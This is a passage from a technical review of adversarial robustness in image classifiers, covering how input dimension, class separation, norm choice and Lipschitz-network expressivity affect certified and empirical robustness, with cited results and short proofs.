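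Melamed and colleagues bound the effect for two-layer networks in which only the first layer is trained. If half the hidden units are active, their bounds put the Euclidean length of the perpendicular part of the gradient between about 0.5 and 1 for these enlarged images, with high probability. The entries of that part are still essentially random, so its ℓ1 norm grows like √d. The proof does not cover the convolutional networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, though a similar mechanism may operate in them.

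Smaller initial weights or weight decay can fix the problem. If the initial weights have a typical size of about 1/d instead of 1/√d, the perpendicular part of the gradient has a Euclidean norm of at most 1/√d and an ℓ1 norm of at most 1. In an experiment on MNIST images projected onto 32 directions, starting with smaller first-layer weights moved the decision boundary farther away in directions outside the subspace and hardly changed it within the subspace. Deep networks can't start with tiny weights in every layer, however, because the signal would shrink to almost nothing before reaching the output.

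Real photographs lie nearly, but not exactly, in a subspace. Melamed and colleagues find that 216 directions capture 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) also proves that a larger gap between d and the data's own dimension makes two-layer ReLU networks more vulnerable to changes that leave the data's space.

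Some classifiers do learn the evenly spread weights. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, trained linear support vector machines to tell 3s from 7s at 28 and at 200 pixels per side. They enlarged the images by interpolation and added a little noise at both sizes. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took perturbations with Euclidean lengths of 4.6 and 31, respectively. Divided by √d, these are 0.164 and 0.155 per pixel, almost the same although d had increased 51-fold. Support vector machines favour weights with a small Euclidean norm, and spreading a weight evenly over copies of a pixel minimises that norm.

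Tanay and Griffin's objection to the linear argument is that w · x grows with d as fast as the adversarial change does, so their ratio stays constant. This holds when the weights line up with the images, as they do here. With random weights, w · x stays about the same size while the adversarial change grows like √d.

The averaging can also be part of the architecture. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that layers which average over groups of a₁, a₂, … values divide the Euclidean norm of the initial gradient by the square root of the product of the aᵢ. If such layers alone shrink the image to a single pixel, the gradient's ℓ1 norm no longer grows with d. On CIFAR-10, networks with average pooling were more robust than those with strided convolutions or max pooling, at similar accuracy. But they were less robust than predicted, because training had made their gradients about ten times larger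 than at initialization.

### Explanations from the shape of the data

Other researchers attribute the sensitivity to the geometry of high-dimensional data, which would affect every classifier, not just neural networks. They rely mainly on concentration of measure. If a set fills half of the unit cube, which contains all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, then at least 99.3% of the cube's volume lies within a Euclidean distance of 1 of that set, whatever the dimension. For comparison, two random points in the CIFAR-10 cube are typically about 23 apart.

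Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turn this into a limit on robustness. Suppose that a classifier assigns a class to at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest density of that class's images, relative to a uniform spread over the cube. With a misprint in the exponent corrected, the theorem states that a random image from the class is either misclassified or within a Euclidean distance ε of a different answer, with a probability of at least

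$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The same formula holds for the max norm but is of little use there. At 8/255 it gives 1 − 5.1U, which is negative because U is at least 1. Shafahi and colleagues point out that some sets come close to this weak bound, so a better proof would not help. For example, if a classifier splits the cube by whether the first colour value is above or below 1/2, only about 6% of the cube lies within 8/255 of the boundary in the max norm, for any d. The argument from concentration in the cube therefore works mainly for the Euclidean norm.

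Even in the Euclidean norm, the limit disappears if U is large enough, and U can be large for images with strongly correlated pixels because they are highly concentrated. Shafahi and colleagues tested the role of dimension by enlarging MNIST, replacing each pixel with a b by b block of copies. They prove that if every MNIST classifier is vulnerable at a Euclidean budget of ε with some probability, then every classifier on the enlarged images is vulnerable at bε with at least that probability, and the converse also holds. One direction follows from averaging each block, which shrinks any perturbation by a factor of at least b. The fundamental limit, measured per pixel, is therefore the same at every image size.

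Ordinarily trained networks did not follow this rule and were much easier to fool on the larger images. With adversarial training, doubling the images' side length roughly doubled the Euclidean perturbation the networks could withstand, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifier. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the training caused the weakness on large images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found much the same on CIFAR-10.

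Shafahi and colleagues also compared MNIST at 56 × 56 pixels (3,136 dimensions) with CIFAR-10 (3,072 dimensions). The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. The two tasks have nearly the same dimension and the same number of classes, so some other property of the images must matter. They attribute the difference to complexity, since CIFAR-10 images vary more and spread over more of the cube.

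*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) had used a similar geometric argument for artificial data on two concentric spheres, where a model can make adversarial examples rarer only by making fewer ordinary errors. But this argument may not explain real networks, because geometry alone would have allowed the best MNIST models at the time to be more robust. The paper constructs a hypothetical set of errors for MNIST that contains only 1% of the images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the data, much further than those models' errors.

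A newer explanation is based on the regions that a network assigns to each class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) sampled images that a network classifies with at least 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, these samples varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of one class varied in at most about 20. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more accurate under max-norm attacks of 8/255.

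However, each sample began as random noise and stopped changing once the network classified it with high confidence. The high dimension may therefore come largely from the noise, and mainly show that almost any noise image has a confidently classified image nearby. That is a serious weakness, but it is nearly the same thing as adversarial vulnerability, so the correlation is weak evidence about the cause.

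### Images from 64 to 400 pixels

Enlarging small images by copying pixels tests only one way of raising d. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (June 2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues instead shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. They used photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed (VegSeed), photographs of 30 kinds of food (Food-30), and AI-generated images to be sorted by which of ten generators made them (ResynthDB). For each dataset and size, they trained four architectures in four ways, for a total of 192 networks: without a defence, with adversarial training, with JPEG-compressed inputs, and with denoised inputs.

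They first checked whether the concentration theorems apply to such images. For each class, they measured the volume of a box around all its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and wrote this volume as e^(−λd). The average λ for VegSeed was 0.80 at 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96, so the classes occupy a tiny and rapidly shrinking part of the cube, and the density U is at least e^(λd). With λ = 0.8, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee for mean squared changes per colour value below about λ/π = 0.25, a typical change of half the full pixel range. The attacks in the study needed mean squared changes of only about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, or less.

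The volumes are rough, because the VegSeed boxes come from flipped, rotated and otherwise altered versions of only 300 photographs per class. But λ would have to be thousands of times smaller for the theorem to be informative. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that the concentration theorems can't settle whether adversarial examples are inevitable, because the theorems' assumptions fail for real images. Pal, Sulam and Vidal had proved in 2023 that robust classification is possible only if at least one class is concentrated in this way. That condition isn't sufficient, since the classes must also be far enough apart.

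The attacks nevertheless seemed to get easier as the images grew. For each network, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues searched for the smallest Euclidean perturbation that changed the classification of each correctly classified image, then recorded the mean squared error that was enough to fool the network on 90% of those images. For the most robust network at each size, this error fell by a factor of about 6 to 22 as the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels. They call this a curse of dimensionality, but leave open whether it comes from geometry, the data or the networks.

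Mean squared error (MSE) is the squared Euclidean length divided by d, so it falls as d grows when the length stays the same. The table converts the reported MSEs for the most robust networks into a total Euclidean length, √(d · MSE), and a typical change per colour value, √MSE.

| Dataset | Measure | 64 pixels | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Mean squared error, × 10⁻⁶ | 667 | 100 | 74 | 43 |
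| | Total Euclidean length | 2.86 | 2.22 | 3.80 | 4.55 |
| | Typical change, × 1/255 | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Food-30 | Mean squared error, × 10⁻⁶ | 315 | 149 | 87 | 57 |
| | Total Euclidean length | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.21 |
| | Typical change, × 1/255 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| ResynthDB | Mean squared error, × 10⁻⁶ | 71 | 38 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| | Total Euclidean length | 0.93 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
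| | Typical change, × 1/255 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

On Food-30, the network for 400-pixel images withstood a Euclidean perturbation 2.6 times as long as the one for 64-pixel images did, but the typical change per value was 2.4 times smaller. The larger images were therefore safer under a fixed Euclidean budget but more vulnerable under a fixed change per pixel. VegSeed shows the same reversal between the smallest and largest sizes. On ResynthDB, the Euclidean length changed little. The best ResynthDB network at 400 pixels shrinks its input to 224 pixels internally, and the best one that uses all 400 withstood a length of 0.85, slightly below the value at 64 pixels.

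Between 64 and 400 pixels per side, √d increases by a factor of 6.25. If sensitivity per unit of Euclidean length did not depend on d, as in a newly initialized network, and the margins stayed the same, the total length would stay constant and the change per value would fall by a factor of 6.25. An undefended MobileNet on Food-30 came close to this, with total lengths of 0.39, 0.38, 0.43 and 0.46. If networks made full use of averaging and the extra detail had no effect, the change per value would stay constant and the total length would rise by a factor of 6.25. The adversarially trained networks on Food-30 were about halfway between these two cases.

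A few networks were less robust on larger images by either measure. For an undefended ResNet-50 on ResynthDB, the total perturbation length fell from 0.29 at 64 pixels to 0.16 at 400, so rescaling the budget does not explain all of the trend. Identifying an image's generator may depend on faint traces that shrinking the image removes, and a network that relies on them would be easy to fool at full size.

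Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran no max-norm attacks. The typical change per value is only the Euclidean distance divided by √d, and the true max-norm distances may have fallen more slowly.

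## How far apart the classes are in each norm

The distance between classes limits the radius that any training method can certify. If two images with different labels are a distance D apart, the image halfway between them is D/2 from each. A classifier can give that image only one label, so at least one of the two original images has a certified radius of at most D/2. If every class score is 1-Lipschitz, the margins at the two images also add up to at most 2D, because the two labels' scores can each change by at most D between the images.

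A simple classifier reaches this limit in any norm. It scores each class by the distance from the input x to the nearest example of that class, with a minus sign so that closer classes score higher:

$$f_k(x) = -\min_{x' \text{ in class } k} \|x - x'\| .$$

By the triangle inequality, moving x by δ changes its distance to any example by at most ‖δ‖, so the smallest of these distances also changes by at most ‖δ‖. Every score is therefore 1-Lipschitz in whichever norm measures the distances. Let s be the class separation, the smallest distance between two examples with different labels. At an example of class y, the score of y is 0 and all the others are −s or lower, so the margin is at least s. Moving x by δ can lower the score of y by at most ‖δ‖ and raise another score by at most ‖δ‖, so the certified radius is half the margin, which is at least s/2. Zhang and colleagues use this nearest-neighbour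 construction for data made of zeros and ones, where s is always 1 in the max norm.

### Separations in real datasets

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) measured max-norm separations in four image datasets. SVHN contains photographs of digits from house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a nine-class selection from ImageNet. The distances below are between images with different labels.

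| Dataset | Budget ε | Closest training pair (s) | Closest test and training image | Best possible radius, s/2 | Ratio of s/2 to ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 | 18 |

In every dataset, s/2 is larger than the budget, and on MNIST it also exceeds the stricter budget of 0.3. One SVHN training image appears twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, which would make s zero. Before measuring s, Yang and colleagues removed both copies and one very noisy image from the set of 73,257. They also removed a few images from Restricted ImageNet, including three that appeared both as a cat and as a dog.

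These measurements only loosely constrain Euclidean distances. A max-norm separation of 0.212 on CIFAR-10 implies only that the Euclidean separation is between 0.212 and 11.7, which is √d times larger. For MNIST, *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) lists the distances between a 7 and a 9 that are unusually close in the ℓ1 norm. They are 19.9 apart in ℓ1, 3.21 in the Euclidean norm and 0.996 in the max norm. No classifier can be right throughout the ℓ1 balls of radius 10 around these two digits, or the Euclidean balls of radius 2, because the balls overlap. Researchers have used both budgets on MNIST. With a max-norm budget of 0.3, the balls are well separated.

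### Existing and being learnable

The separations show that some classifier is both accurate and robust on the images in these datasets. To check that an ordinary network can represent such a classifier, Yang and colleagues trained a network on the CIFAR-10 test images as well as the training images. It classified 99.99% of them correctly under max-norm attacks of 8/255.

Without access to the test images, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave about 93% accuracy under attack on the training images but only 43.5% on the test images. The best result came from combining the TRADES penalty with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Adding dropout to TRADES raised test accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% and narrowed the gap between training and test images from 43 points to 26, mostly by lowering accuracy on the training images.

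The nearest-neighbour classifier has its own trouble with new images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, give a condition under which it stays correct for every change of size up to ε. Suppose that every possible image of a class lies within δ of some training image of that class. A changed image is then at most δ + ε from the nearest training image of its own class and at least s − ε from any image of another class. The classifier is right if

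$$\delta + \varepsilon < s - \varepsilon, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta < s - 2\varepsilon .$$

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, δ would have to be below about 0.15. Yang and colleagues found that a test image was on average 0.479 from the nearest training image of another class, which suggests that the real distances are about three times larger. When they gave the images random labels, the average distance to the nearest training image with a different label was 0.475. With ten random labels, that image is usually the nearest training image of any kind, so the nearest image is hardly any closer than the nearest image of another class. Max-norm distance between raw images is therefore a poor guide to what they show.

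Separation between classes does not guarantee that any learning method will find a robust classifier. The *No Free Robustness* theorem in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) shows that, for any training set size, there is a family of two-class problems on which every learning method has an average robust accuracy below 51%. Yet each problem has a perfectly robust classifier, and a simple method learns a linear classifier with perfect ordinary accuracy. These problems are artificial, and nobody has shown that photographs behave like them. Yang and colleagues attribute the shortfall in robustness on real images to current training methods, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the separations alone.

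### Why one boundary may not serve every norm

The nearest-neighbour construction gives a different classifier for each norm, and sometimes no single classifier can achieve the best radius in every norm. For example, if class A has one example at (0, 0) and class B has one at (2, 1), the examples are 2.24 apart in the Euclidean norm and 2 apart in the max norm, so the best possible radii are 1.12 and 1. The point (1.1, 0.1) is 1.10 from A in the Euclidean norm, so a classifier with the best Euclidean radius must label it A. The same point is 0.9 from B in the max norm, so a classifier with the best max-norm radius must label it B. This conflict is mild, since reducing both radii by 6% removes it.

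Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show how different the boundaries can be in high dimensions. Let one class be a sphere of radius 1 and the other a sphere of radius 3 with the same centre, in 3,072 dimensions. The best Euclidean boundary is the sphere of radius 2, at a distance of 1 from both classes. For the max norm, they take the boundary made of all points that are equally far from the two classes in that norm. To find one such point, rest a cube on top of the inner sphere and enlarge it until its upper corners touch the outer sphere. If the cube's half-width is Δ, a corner has d − 1 coordinates equal to Δ and one equal to 1 + 2Δ, so

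$$(d-1)\Delta^2 + (1+2\Delta)^2 = 3^2, \qquad \Delta \approx 0.050 .$$

The centre of the cube lies on the max-norm boundary and is only 0.05 from the inner sphere. A classifier with this boundary therefore has a Euclidean radius of at most 0.05, instead of 1, at the nearest point on that sphere, and this radius shrinks like 1/√d as the dimension grows.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's spheres show that training for the max norm alone can give very poor Euclidean robustness, even when one boundary works for both norms. The spheres do not support the paper's stronger conclusion that no single boundary is optimal in every norm. The max-norm separation is 2/√d, so the best possible max-norm radius is 1/√d, or 0.018. The optimal Euclidean boundary, the sphere of radius 2, achieves this, so it is optimal in both norms when judged by the worst case.

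In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove that every classifier faces a conflict between robustness in different norms on an artificial task. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₀, equals y most of the time. The other d features are Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is proportional to 1/√d. Each of these weak features barely predicts y alone, but their sum predicts it well.

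In an example with d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, where x₀ equals y 95% of the time, the sum of the weak features has a mean of 200 or −200, depending on y, and a standard deviation of 100. A max-norm change of 0.04 can move the sum by 400, enough to swap the two means. An ℓ1 change of 2 can move the sum by only 2, but it can instead turn x₀ from 1 into −1.

| Classifier | No change | Max-norm change of 0.04 | ℓ1 change of 2 |
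|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₀ | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

Combining the features does not help, because any classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%, and a classifier that always gives the same answer already reaches that total. Suppose the max-norm attack changes an input with label 1 so that its weak features look like those of label −1, and the ℓ1 attack reverses the strong feature of an input with label −1. The two results have exactly the same distribution but opposite labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same argument applies with the labels exchanged, and the two cases together give the 100% limit.

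The proof relies on overlapping classes, since Gaussian features can take any value. Yang and colleagues object to an earlier theorem by Tsipras and colleagues about the same task on the grounds that real images are separated by more than twice the usual budgets, so the theorem's conditions fail. The same objection applies here. Finding out whether real networks face such a conflict requires measurement.

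### Training for several norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh trained some networks against attacks in one norm and others against attacks in several norms at once. For the combined training, they attacked each image in every norm and trained on the most damaging result. The attack budgets were 0.3 (ℓ∞), 2 (ℓ2) and 10 (ℓ1) on MNIST, and 4/255 (ℓ∞) and 7.8 (ℓ1) on CIFAR-10. The last column, often called union accuracy, is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under all the attacks.

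| Dataset | Trained against | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 91.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% | 6.8% |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 0.4% | 71.8% | 68.0% | 0.4% |
| MNIST | ℓ1 | 0.0% | 50.6% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | All three | 71.7% | 56.0% | 62.6% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 71.0% | not tested | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 | 53.4% | not tested | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 65.7% | not tested | 62.5% | 61.1% |

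A network that matched the specialist in every norm could reach a union accuracy of 71.8% on MNIST and 66.2% on CIFAR-10. The combined networks fell short of these figures by 19 points on MNIST and 5 points on CIFAR-10.

On MNIST, part of the shortfall comes from the training method. The network trained for the max norm learned to ignore pixel values below 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, so a max-norm attack of 0.3 cannot push them past this threshold. Euclidean and ℓ1 attacks can do so by changing a few pixels a lot, but the gradient is zero below the threshold, so it doesn't show which pixels to change. The network kept 78.1% accuracy under gradient-based Euclidean attacks, but only 14.0% under an attack that needs no gradients. The combined training used gradient-based attacks, so it encouraged the same thresholding.

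Later methods improved the combined training or reduced the computation it required. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) introduced multi steepest descent (MSD), which searches for the worst change over all three balls within a single attack. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* showed that a network already robust in one norm needs only three more passes through CIFAR-10, or one through ImageNet, to become robust in all three.

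Union accuracy remains low on harder datasets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which sends each input to a mixture of specialised networks, reports 18.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.2% for MSD. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, it reaches 39.7%, compared with 35.8%, and its accuracy on unchanged images is 73.6%. These union accuracies were all measured with attacks. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) instead reports certified union accuracy, with gains of 20% on MNIST and 8% on CIFAR-10 over other multi-norm methods.

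The Euclidean part of such tests can be nearly redundant. *RAMP* (2024) gives the standard ImageNet budgets as 255 in ℓ1, 2 in ℓ2 and 4/255 in the max norm. Where the boundary is locally flat, Croce and Hein's bound √(ε₁ε∞) converts the ℓ1 and max-norm budgets to a Euclidean radius of 2, the same as the Euclidean budget. For CIFAR-10, with budgets of 12 and 8/255, it gives 0.61, more than the Euclidean budget of 0.5. The ℓ1 test is much harder to replace. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten published robust networks and found that they were on average 23.5 points less accurate in their worst norm than in the max norm. For those trained on the max norm, ℓ1 attacks consistently did the most damage.

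### What people notice

Researchers usually justify a small budget by saying that people can't see the change. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) tested whether any ℓp norm predicts what people can see. In the experiment, 42 participants increased a change to a photograph step by step until they could just notice it. If a norm measured visibility, all the just-noticeable changes to one photograph would have the same size in that norm. The table gives some of the median sizes.

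| Norm | Photograph | Noticed at a small size | Noticed only at a larger size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Panda | 96 scattered pixels: 35 | Gradient-sign attack: 4,190 |
| ℓ2 | Macaw | PGD attack: 4.1 | Every value by the same amount: 17.3 |
| ℓ∞ | Cat | Block of 101 by 101 pixels: 12/255 | Block of 8 by 12 pixels: 35/255 |

The rows use different photographs and changes, so the table can't be used to rank the norms. Participants noticed a change to 288 red values around the cat's eyes at 37 steps, but they noticed a change to 288 scattered red values only at 62. For a given number of steps, these two changes have the same size in every ℓp norm, so no ℓp norm exactly matches what participants noticed. Of the measures Sen and colleagues tried, the ℓ3 norm came closest to the human data, but it was still an approximation.

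Changes within the usual max-norm budget of 8/255 can be visible. Changing every value of the macaw photograph became noticeable at about 8.5 steps, just above that budget. The PGD attack became noticeable at a typical change of only about 2 steps per value, so it was probably well within the budget. However, the study used only three photographs, and participants could compare each changed image with the original, which makes changes easier to spot.

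Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, collected human ratings of attacked images and also found that ℓp norms do not correlate with them. The mismatch is worse for changes that rotate or shift the image. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that a slight rotation is almost invisible but very large in any ℓp norm, and that a small ℓp change can remove an edge that matters to a viewer. When Tramèr and Boneh combined max-norm attacks with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels, the accuracy of their max-norm CIFAR-10 network fell from 71.0% to 8.7%.

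According to Tanay and Griffin, Goodfellow and colleagues originally chose the max norm because digital devices do not register sufficiently small changes to a pixel. Tanay and Griffin call the choice reasonable but arbitrary, since viewers also notice how many pixels have changed.

Goodfellow made a stronger argument in 2018, that a good test should allow large changes to the input without letting the correct label change. Moving every value of an MNIST digit by 0.3 leaves it readable, but the change has a Euclidean length of 8.4 and an ℓ1 length of 235. Balls of those sizes contain digits from other classes, such as the 7 and the 9 that are 3.21 apart in Euclidean distance and 19.9 apart in ℓ1, but the max-norm ball of radius 0.3 contains none. The max norm therefore gives a clear test, because the correct label is known throughout the ball. The separations measured by Yang and colleagues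 extend the argument to colour photographs.

That is a good reason to use the max norm for comparing certification methods, but it doesn't make a max-norm certificate a general guarantee of safety. The max norm describes faint noise across a whole image well, but an ℓ1 budget is a better fit for a small sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. If an attacker could do either, the relevant figure is the union accuracy.

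## Why ordinary layers lose expressive power in the max norm

The classes in common image datasets are far enough apart to allow max-norm radii well above the usual budgets, yet early Lipschitz networks certified much smaller ones. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, looked for the cause by training MNIST networks with a penalty on the product of the layers' gains. A stronger penalty enlarged the certified radii at first but eventually only reduced accuracy. The certificates were about as weak on the training images as on new ones, and larger networks or longer training hardly helped. This pattern suggests underfitting, in that the networks apparently could not represent a robust enough function even for the training images.

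### A fixed budget for each row

The obvious way to build a network that is 1-Lipschitz in the max norm is to limit the absolute sum of every row of weights to 1, which keeps each layer's gain at 1 or less, and to use 1-Lipschitz activations, such as ReLU, that act on each coordinate separately:

$$x^{(l)} = \sigma\big(W x^{(l-1)} + b\big), \qquad \sum_j |W_{ij}| \le 1 \ \text{ for every row } i.$$

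Zhang and colleagues call this a standard Lipschitz network. The row limit is easy to enforce. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (2018), Anil, Lucas and Grosse replace any row that exceeds the limit with the nearest row that meets it. This shrinks every weight toward zero by the same amount, and weights smaller than that amount become zero. For example, (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) becomes (0.7, 0.3, 0).

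But under this limit, a neuron can respond fully to one input or weakly to many. If it weights 784 inputs equally, each weight is 1/784, and a change to a single input has almost no effect. Random weights also shrink the signal. If a row of 784 Gaussian weights is scaled so that its absolute values sum to 1, inputs with random signs produce an output about 22 times smaller than a typical input. Several such layers would leave almost no signal, which may be one reason Huster and colleagues found the max-norm penalty hard to optimize in deeper networks.

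In the Euclidean norm, a layer can mix its inputs without shrinking any vector, because orthogonal matrices preserve length. But the only square matrices that preserve the max norm of every vector are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs. Suppose a d × d matrix preserves the max norm. Its gain is 1, so no row's absolute sum exceeds 1. Changing input j alone by 1 must change some output by 1, so column j contains an entry of 1 or −1, and every other entry in that row must be zero. The d columns therefore have these entries in d different rows, so each row and each column has exactly one nonzero entry.

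A layer with more outputs than inputs can copy all its inputs and also compute mixtures of them, so mixing doesn't have to destroy information. But when only one input changes, each mixture changes by less than that input does.

### Logical OR

A classifier for the logical OR function must output "yes" if at least one of its d inputs is 1 and "no" if all are 0. Its simplest test cases are the zero vector and the d unit vectors e₁ to e_d, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere.

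A linear score w · x + b changes by wᵢ between the zero vector and the standard basis vector eᵢ. The score is 1-Lipschitz in the max norm when the absolute values of its weights sum to at most 1. In d dimensions, at least one weight then has absolute value at most 1/d, so the score separates some eᵢ from the zero vector by at most 1/d. The maximum of the coordinates is also 1-Lipschitz in the max norm, but it is 0 at the zero vector and 1 at every eᵢ.

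To turn these scores into certificates, let M be the largest coordinate, and score "yes" as M and "no" as 1 − M. The margin is 1 on every test case, so the certified radius is 1/2, which is the largest possible because the two classes are a distance of 1 apart. If we use the average A of the coordinates instead, the best scores are A and 1/d − A, which give a margin of only 1/d and a certified radius of 1/(2d). For the 784 inputs of an MNIST image, that radius is 0.00064, about a sixth of one step of 1/255.

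### Why more layers do not help

One might expect a deep network with a well-chosen activation to do better than the average, but Zhang and colleagues prove that it cannot. Their proof tracks how far a neuron's output moves over a whole list of input pairs (u₁, v₁), (u₂, v₂) and so on. For a neuron f(x) = σ(w · x + b) in a standard Lipschitz network,

$$\sum_i |f(u_i)-f(v_i)| \;\le\; \sum_j |w_j| \sum_i |u_{ij}-v_{ij}| \;\le\; \max_j \sum_i |u_{ij}-v_{ij}| .$$

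The first inequality holds because a 1-Lipschitz activation cannot move two values further apart. The second holds because the absolute weights sum to at most 1. So if each input coordinate changes by at most T in total over all the pairs, so does each neuron in the first layer. The same argument applies to every later layer, up to the class scores.

For OR, the pairs are (0, e₁), (0, e₂), …, (0, e_d). Each coordinate changes in only one pair, by 1, so T = 1. Each of the two class scores therefore moves by at most 1 in total over the d pairs, so for at least one pair the two scores' movements add up to at most 2/d. The correct answer changes between the two inputs of that pair, so the margins at those inputs also add up to at most 2/d. At least one of the inputs therefore has a margin of at most 1/d and a certified radius of at most 1/(2d).

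The theorem covers every non-constant symmetric Boolean function, meaning every yes-or-no function of zeros and ones that depends only on the number of ones. Besides OR, these include AND, majority vote and parity (whether the number of ones is odd). For each of them, there is a dataset on which no standard Lipschitz network can certify every example at a radius above 1/(2d), while a nearest-neighbour classifier would certify a radius of 1/2.

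The proof is nearly the same as for OR. As the number of ones increases from 0 to d, adding a single 1 must change the answer at some point. Take all pairs of inputs on either side of that point that differ in one coordinate. By symmetry, each coordinate changes in exactly 1/d of the pairs, so the average movement of each score is again at most 1/d. For majority vote, these pairs form an exponentially large dataset, but Zhang and colleagues show that d + 1 examples are enough to prove a slightly weaker limit of 1/d.

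A second theorem concerns order statistics, such as the maximum, the minimum and the median. The k-th largest coordinate is 1-Lipschitz in the max norm for every k. But for any standard Lipschitz network f with two or more inputs, some point x in the unit cube satisfies

$$|f(x) - x_{(k)}| \ge \frac12 - \frac{1}{2d},$$

where x₍ₖ₎ is the k-th largest coordinate. To prove this, take pairs of inputs with k and k − 1 ones. The k-th largest coordinate is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, but for some pair the network's outputs differ by at most 1/d. Its two errors therefore add up to at least 1 − 1/d, and one of them is at least half of that.

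With d = 784, the largest error is at least 0.4994, compared with 0.5 for a network that always returned 0.5. Zhang and colleagues also find a cube of side at least 1/10 on which the error is at least 1/20 everywhere, so the errors are not confined to isolated points.

Both limits are exact, since simple standard networks reach them. It is less certain how much they explain about real images. Zhang and colleagues point out that MNIST pixels are almost all black or white, but recognising a digit isn't a symmetric Boolean function. The inequality behind the proof still applies to any data, and it implies that a score's average movement over a set of image pairs cannot exceed the average change in the pixel that changes most.

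The unusually similar 7 and 9 in Goodfellow's example differ by almost 1 in at least one pixel, so a network can tell them apart from that pixel alone. Other pairs may differ in other pixels. Suppose many such pairs of 7s and 9s each had a total difference of about 20, and these differences were spread evenly over the 784 pixels across all the pairs. Each pixel would then differ by about 0.025 on average, and no standard Lipschitz network could certify all of these digits at a radius above 0.013. Real differences are concentrated near the middle of the image, so the actual limit is probably looser, but the usual budgets of 0.1 and 0.3 are about 8 and 23 times larger than 0.013.

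### Are activations to blame?

Earlier researchers attributed the loss of expressive power to the activation function. Huster and colleagues showed that if a ReLU network represents |x|, the product of its layers' max-norm gains must be at least 2, although the Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1. The usual construction is |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where the last layer has weights 1 and 1 and therefore a gain of 2.

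The proof that no other construction does better uses the sum of the changes in a function's slope along a line, plus the steepness at its two ends. For a straight line of slope 1, this total is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Applying ReLU never increases the total, and a linear layer multiplies it by at most the layer's gain. For |x|, the slope changes from −1 to 1, so the total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and the product of gains must be at least 2. A zigzag with n turns between slopes of 1 and −1 has a total of 2n + 2, so it needs a product of at least n + 1. With nine turns, the product is at least 10 although the function's steepness is only 1, so the certified radius would be at least ten times too small.

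Anil and colleagues gave a related explanation for the Euclidean norm. They proved that a network must be linear if its layers have Euclidean gains of at most 1, its activation functions never decrease, and its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. With ReLU, the gradient can keep its full length only if every unit that affects the output stays on, in which case ReLU leaves those units' values unchanged.

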